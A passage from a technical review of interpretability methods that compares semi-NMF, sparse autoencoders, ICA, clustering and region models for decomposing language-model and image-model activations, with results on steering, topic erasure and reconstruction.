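Amplifying the shared neurons raised the logits of all seven days, by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying a day's own neurons raised that day's logit and lowered those of the other days in 40 of 42 cases. Both exceptions involved neighbouring days, with Thursday's neurons slightly raising Wednesday's logit and Saturday's raising Sunday's.

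This is more direct evidence than the steering scores because it doesn't depend on a judge and predicts a specific pattern. It fits the idea that the model builds "Tuesday" from a general code for days plus an adjustment. The adjustment is largely subtractive, since Tuesday's neurons raise "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lower every other day by at least 2.2.

The result for the shared neurons is harder to judge because Shafran and colleagues report no changes for words other than the days. A rise of 5 makes the days more likely only if other words rise by less. Amplifying an equally large group of random neurons would have been a useful control. The experiment also covers only one prompt and one family of concepts.

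A broader test used 873 sentences about objects and their components, such as cars and tyres. It compared the words each broad part promoted with those its narrower parts promoted. In Llama, 46% of the narrower parts' top words were among the broad part's top 50, versus 5% for randomly paired parts. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

Shafran and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that the hierarchy is in the model, not an artefact of the factorisation. But the second factorisation rebuilds each narrow part as a sum of broad ones, so related parts would probably promote some of the same words even if the model had no hierarchy. Random pairs lack this built-in similarity. Running the same two-level factorisation on shuffled activations would show how much overlap the method produces by itself.

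*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) started from the features of transcoders, which are networks with sparse features that learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. It matched each feature with its four most similar neurons and pulled the feature towards them. This could bring features closer to their single nearest neuron. In many cases the other three neurons also had related meanings, but the automated evaluations did not capture this. The evidence that groups explain more than the best single neuron therefore came mostly from reading examples.

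### Larger runs and a practical test

The experiments on detection and steering used fewer than 500 parts, and Shafran and colleagues left open whether the method would work with thousands. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey whose authors include Shafran and Geva, describes semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small tests and says systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

When members of the same group moved to a larger scale, they changed the method. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained models with 1,000 to 32,000 components on 100 million activations from the residual streams of Llama and Gemma. They used mixtures of factor analysers, which divide the space of activations into regions. For an activation in region k, the model is

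a ≈ μₖ + zWₖ

where μₖ is the centre of the region, Wₖ holds ten directions in which activations vary around it, and the coordinates z may be negative. This is closer to vector quantisation, with some variation allowed around each prototype, than to a sum of parts.

Shafran and colleagues argue that methods based on single directions split a concept with several dimensions across many features, without recording that those features belong together. Weekdays are one such concept, since earlier research found that GPT-2 arranges them in a circle. The objection applies to semi-NMF as well as to SAEs. The new method often steered better than SAEs, but this is not evidence about whether semi-NMF itself would scale.

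Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, also applied semi-NMF to the practical task of making a model forget a topic such as Harry Potter. The work comes from the same laboratory, so it is not an independent replication. Their method finds parts related to the topic in MLP activations and removes the corresponding directions from the model's weights. They compared it with CRISP, which trains the model to suppress SAE features for the topic, and with RMU, which pushes the model's representations of the topic towards random vectors.

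They combined each method with EMBER, an edit to the embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each token. EMBER factorises these vectors too, but with coefficients of either sign. The models then answered multiple-choice questions about the erased topic, where guessing gives 25%, and about similar topics that they should still know. Averages over 18 topics, in per cent, were:

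| Method | Gemma, erased topic | Gemma, similar topics | Llama, erased topic | Llama, similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 73.3 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 92.4 |
| Semi-NMF | 43.7 | 69.9 | 43.8 | 75.1 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 36.9 | 76.6 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 22.8 | 78.0 |
| Semi-NMF with EMBER | 37.7 | 77.8 | 29.1 | 76.4 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2 | 82.0 | 26.9 | 79.2 |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9 | 80.8 | 22.2 | 81.6 |

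Removing the parts clearly reduced what the models could answer, so the parts contain some of the knowledge. But semi-NMF alone erased the least and did the most damage to similar topics, though sometimes by very small margins. The SAE-based method did better on both measures, although semi-NMF had beaten it in the steering test.

The advantage of semi-NMF with EMBER was that the erased knowledge was harder to relearn. Suslik and colleagues tested this by training the edited models on a few paragraphs about the erased topic. With semi-NMF and EMBER, Llama's accuracy rose by about 6 points, to 35%. It reached 70% after RMU alone and 47% after RMU with EMBER, and 76% after CRISP alone and 52% after CRISP with EMBER. Suslik and colleagues suggest that methods that locate knowledge and then edit it resist relearning better than methods that retrain the model.

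### Models that take images and text

Multimodal models, which answer in text about an image, also have internal vectors with both positive and negative entries. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) therefore uses semi-NMF. It learns parts for one output word at a time. For "dog", each row of A is the model's internal vector for an image that led it to produce that word. As with CRAFT's factorisations of single classes, the parts can describe only what varies among these images. They divide the concept into kinds or settings, but they do not show what separates a dog from a cat.

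Later work has also used SAEs to steer such models. *SAE++* (2026) stacks several SAEs to learn concepts at different levels and tests whether amplifying or suppressing a concept changes the model's answers. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the method inserted the target concept in 72.6% of cases, compared with 60.9% for its strongest single low-level feature and 4.7% without steering. Suppression succeeded less often, in 35.7% of cases. These averages cover only ten concepts, and the comparison did not include semi-NMF, so it does not show whether semi-NMF or stacked SAEs find better parts in a multimodal model.

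## Comparison with sparse autoencoders and other decompositions

Semi-NMF steered a language model better than SAEs did, but was worse at making it forget a topic. Neither result shows which method finds better parts, because the methods differ in several ways. Writing both methods in one formula separates these differences.

### One formula, seven sets of constraints

Most of these methods look for the U and W that minimise

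‖A − UW‖² + λ · (penalty on U)

and each puts its own limits on the signs and number of parts. In PCA, k-means and plain NMF, λ is zero. Fel and colleagues took a similar view of image classifiers in their 2023 paper *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, which treats concept extraction as a case of dictionary learning, a general name for such factorisations. K-SVD, a classical dictionary learning algorithm, alternates between finding a few non-zero coefficients for each example and updating the parts.

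Let p be the number of entries in an activation vector. The usual forms of the methods are:

| Method | Coefficients | Parts | Number of parts | Coefficients of a new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | a single 1, otherwise 0 | either sign | any | nearest prototype |
| PCA | either sign | either sign, perpendicular | at most p | matrix multiplication |
| ICA | either sign | either sign | at most p | matrix multiplication |
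| NMF | non-negative | non-negative | usually below p | non-negative least squares |
| Semi-NMF | non-negative | either sign | usually below p | non-negative least squares |
| K-SVD | either sign, few non-zero | either sign | usually above p | sparse solver |
| SAE | non-negative, few non-zero | either sign | usually above p | learned encoder |

ICA fits the formula only loosely. With p components it reconstructs the data exactly, so it must select parts by the statistics of their coefficients rather than by reconstruction error.

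To turn semi-NMF into a ReLU SAE, one would raise the number of parts above p, penalise the sum of the coefficients and replace the least-squares solver with an encoder. Superposition is the reason for the first two changes.

### More features than dimensions

A space with p dimensions has only p mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use such directions to represent more features than the space has dimensions. The features interfere with one another, but not much if only a few are active at a time.

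Suppose a layer with two units represents three features by the directions (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. PCA with two components reconstructs every activation perfectly, but it cannot give each of the three features its own component. Semi-NMF with two parts cannot reconstruct all the activations, because non-negative combinations of two parts cover less than half of the plane.

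If a layer represents thousands of features, a small factorisation with 25 or 400 parts has to merge many of them or leave them in the residual. This is less of a problem when the rows of A come from a narrow source, such as one class of images, because those inputs may involve only a few of the features. However, the parts then describe only those inputs, which is why CRAFT found "ski pants" in an image of an astronaut.

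Non-negative coefficients alone do not guarantee a unique decomposition, however. The three directions sum to zero, so the coefficients (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same vector, and only a penalty on the coefficients favours the simpler set. Plain NMF has a similar problem once it has as many parts as units, because the individual units can then serve as the parts.

The same example shows that an encoder can be less accurate than a solver. If one or two of the three features are active, each with a coefficient of 1, there are six possible vectors. A solver with a very small penalty recovers almost exactly the right coefficients for all six, but no single-layer ReLU encoder can. The first feature is present in (1, 0), (½, 0.87) and (½, −0.87), so the encoder's output for it must be 1 at all three points. These points do not lie on a line, so a linear function plus a constant that equals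 1 at all three equals 1 everywhere. The encoder would therefore also output 1 for the first feature where it is absent.

An SAE's encoder needs only one matrix multiplication per example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this speed as the main advantage of SAEs over classical dictionary learning, though classical dictionary learning can still find better parts in some cases.

### Fidelity and sparsity in an image classifier

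In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) compared three methods on ResNet-50: classical dictionary learning, an SAE and bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits clusters in two. They collected 50,000 activation vectors per layer, one from each image, and used eight parts per channel. The SAE's coefficients came from its encoder, and those for the other methods came from Lasso regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients.

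Their relative error is the length of the residual divided by the length of the activation vector. The brackets show the percentage of coefficients that were zero.

| Layer | Dictionary learning | SAE | Bisecting k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.60 (99.5) | 1.90 (96.2) | 0.37 (99.5) |
| 2.2 | 0.78 (99.6) | 1.25 (97.8) | 0.62 (99.6) |
| 3.4 | 0.79 (99.8) | 1.46 (99.3) | 0.66 (99.6) |
| 4.0 | not run | 0.51 (99.2) | 0.61 (99.7) |
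| 4.2 | not run | 0.48 (99.1) | 0.51 (99.4) |

Kim and colleagues chose k-means for the rest of their work because it had the lowest error in most layers. But in six of the eight layers they tested, the SAE had a relative error above 1, which is worse than a reconstruction of all zeros. This suggests a problem with its training or scaling more than a general weakness of SAEs. In the last two layers, where the SAE worked properly, it had the lowest error, though it used somewhat more active parts.

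The number of parts may also have favoured clustering. The last layer has 2,048 channels and therefore 16,384 prototypes, or about one for every three of the 50,000 vectors. Kim and colleagues left out dictionary learning in the last two layers because of the computation it required, and they did not test NMF. Hossain and colleagues included NMF in their ResNet-50 comparison, where k-means was also the sparser method.

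### Stability across runs and models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists instability as a known problem of SAEs, meaning that training runs differing only in their random starting values can produce different features. It also lists features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that split or absorb one another.

Kim and colleagues mention instability as a reason to tie parts to the data, as k-means does, and point to Archetypal SAE (2025) as a similar remedy for SAEs. This method keeps every part within the convex hull of the activations, so each part is a weighted average of real activation vectors. Convex NMF has the same constraint, W = CA. The constraint stops parts from drifting into regions without data, but many different sets of parts can satisfy it, so it does not guarantee on its own that two runs agree.

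Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models*, measured a related kind of agreement, between separately trained models. The models were trained on data from wearable sensors worn by about 172,000 people, one on pulse signals and another on movement. Each represented a person as a vector of 256 numbers. The researchers split each model's vectors into 256 parts with PCA, ICA or NMF, then paired the parts of the two models so that their coefficients correlated as strongly as possible across people.

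They ranked the pairs by correlation and measured the area under the resulting curve. The area was 0.39 for NMF, 0.32 for the original entries of the vectors and 0.21 for ICA. ICA had the few strongest matches, but its correlations then fell quickly, while NMF's stayed high across many more pairs.

NMF's higher score need not mean that more of its parts have a shared meaning. Many NMF coefficients can rise and fall together, which would give many pairs a moderate correlation, whereas ICA makes the coefficients within a model uncorrelated. When Katuwal and colleagues allowed each model's parts to be combined before matching, all the methods reached correlations of about 0.99 for the best matches. The methods therefore seem to divide the same shared information differently.

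Katuwal and colleagues chose ICA for studying links with health conditions because each of its parts was associated with the fewest conditions. They left SAEs to future work. Their experiment does not show whether NMF would find the same parts if run twice on the same model.

### ICA as a cheaper alternative

Training large sets of SAEs takes a lot of compute. Liu and Han (2026) report in *ICA Lens* that Gemma Scope required hundreds of SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. They propose starting with independent component analysis (ICA), which they fitted to one million activations per layer.

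ICA first subtracts the average activation and rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction. It then rotates the axes until the coefficients along each one are as far as possible from a normal distribution. The idea is that a useful part is inactive for most tokens and strongly active for a few. Excess kurtosis is one measure of this. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and about 95 for a coefficient that is 1 for 1% of tokens and 0 for the rest. Liu and Han found that SAE features already had higher kurtosis than random directions, although SAE training does not optimise for it.

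Standard ICA often fails to converge on language-model activations. In GPT-2 Small, it converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this to 10 by scaling every activation vector to the same length and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged. For the remaining layers, they reduced the number of components.

They then drew 150 components at random from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Annotators labelled 127 of them with high confidence and found 8 unclear. A second expert wrote new prompts to test the 127 labels and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This is good evidence that people can make sense of ICA components, but SAE features did not go through the same procedure, so it does not show that ICA components are clearer.

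Two automated tests did include SAEs. In sparse probing, where a classifier recognises a concept from a few coefficients, ICA performed about as well as public SAEs and better than PCA. In the other test, Liu and Han removed the features most closely linked to a class and checked whether this affected that class's classifier more than the others. ICA did better when they removed a small or moderate number of features, but SAEs matched and sometimes outperformed ICA when they removed more. Liu and Han caution that this test can be sensitive to its settings.

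For both tests, they split each ICA coefficient s into two non-negative ones:

s · w = max(s, 0) · w + max(−s, 0) · (−w)

This rewrites ICA as a semi-NMF whose parts come in opposite pairs, with at most one of each pair active. The two sides of a component can have different meanings, so the annotators labelled them separately. Liu and Han did not test semi-NMF, though it would have been a natural addition.

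ICA and SAEs find overlapping but different parts. Most ICA components had a moderate cosine similarity to their nearest SAE feature. In one sentence about a visit to a bank, SAE features tended to peak at single words, while an ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". ICA's main limitation is that it finds at most p components. Even if the positive and negative sides of each component are counted separately, this is far fewer parts than superposition may require.

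### Regions instead of directions

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran and colleagues replaced single directions with regions, each with a centre and ten directions around it. Their model also fits the common formula, with the centres and directions as the rows of W, so 1,000 regions give 11,000 rows. The coefficients of the centres are non-negative and sum to one, while those of the directions can have either sign. Sparsity applies to whole blocks of rows, because an activation mostly uses the rows of one or a few regions.

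To compare region models with SAEs, Shafran and colleagues used each method to split 50 activations into sums of vectors, then measured what fraction of the vectors' total length came from interpretable ones. The fraction averaged 0.96 for region models and 0.29 for SAEs. The gap is partly due to how they measured it. A region model had only two vectors to interpret per activation, a centre and an offset, and human annotators judged the offset by looking at neighbouring activations. An SAE had many features, and a language model judged whether each feature's existing public description matched the context, so a meaningful feature with a vague description could count as uninterpretable.

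The localisation test measures something more concrete. It asks whether changing selected parts of an activation changes one fact in the model's answer, such as the continent of a city. A fourth task concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Scores, in per cent, were:

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Regions | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
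| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

Regions beat SAEs on all eight tasks and PCA on seven. However, Shafran and colleagues trained the region models for this test on the benchmark's own training examples, which may have given the region models an advantage over large general-purpose SAEs. PCA beat SAEs on four tasks, so the results are not evidence that more parts are always better.

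The centres alone were enough for the geographical facts in Gemma, but leaving out the directions lowered the score for the position of the answer from 80% to 39%. A method that only assigns activations to clusters would therefore miss some of what the model uses.

In steering, moving activations towards a region's centre achieved a median score roughly twice that of SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one Llama layer. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better still, as did the supervised method ReFT-r1. Using 32,000 regions instead of 1,000 brought no consistent gain.

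Shafran and colleagues found that regions split complex concepts, as SAEs do. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Unlike related SAE features, related regions lie close together, so an analyst can find them by distance.

### The case for and against NMF

*Understanding AI from the Inside* raises three objections to using NMF on neural networks: the activations may be negative, the method does not explicitly encourage sparsity, and finding a large number of parts takes a lot of computation.

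Semi-NMF answers the first objection, and the review notes that most work on network activations has moved to it or to similar methods.

The objection about sparsity is harder to answer because the 1% rule in the semi-NMF experiments on Llama makes the parts sparse, while the argument from superposition is for sparse coefficients. A penalty on the coefficients would address this but add a setting to tune.

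U becomes very large at scale. With 100 million activations and 32,000 parts, the numbers Shafran and colleagues used for their largest region models, U would have 3.2 trillion entries. An SAE doesn't have to store them all, because it computes the coefficients for one batch of examples and then discards them. NMF can also work in batches, but it still has to solve for each example's coefficients. Semi-NMF's steering results came from much smaller factorisations.

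The review mentions three advantages of NMF: its parts are additive, its updates are simple, and its answer is guaranteed to be unique under conditions such as separability. The uniqueness guarantee does not extend to semi-NMF, and researchers have not shown that a trained network's activations meet its conditions.

NMF is also easier to configure than an SAE. It mainly needs a rank and starting values, while an SAE needs a learning rate and a way to control sparsity as well. In the steering comparison, good SAE settings were hard to find, though this was partly because the dataset was small.

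Another advantage of NMF, which SAEs share, is that every coefficient belongs to a known input, so an analyst can interpret a part by reading the inputs that use it most. An SAE's encoder may give less accurate coefficients, however. When NMF is applied to MLP activations, each part is also a list of neurons that researchers can amplify directly, as they did for the days of the week. An SAE trained on the same neurons would give such lists too, so this depends more on the choice of activations than on NMF.
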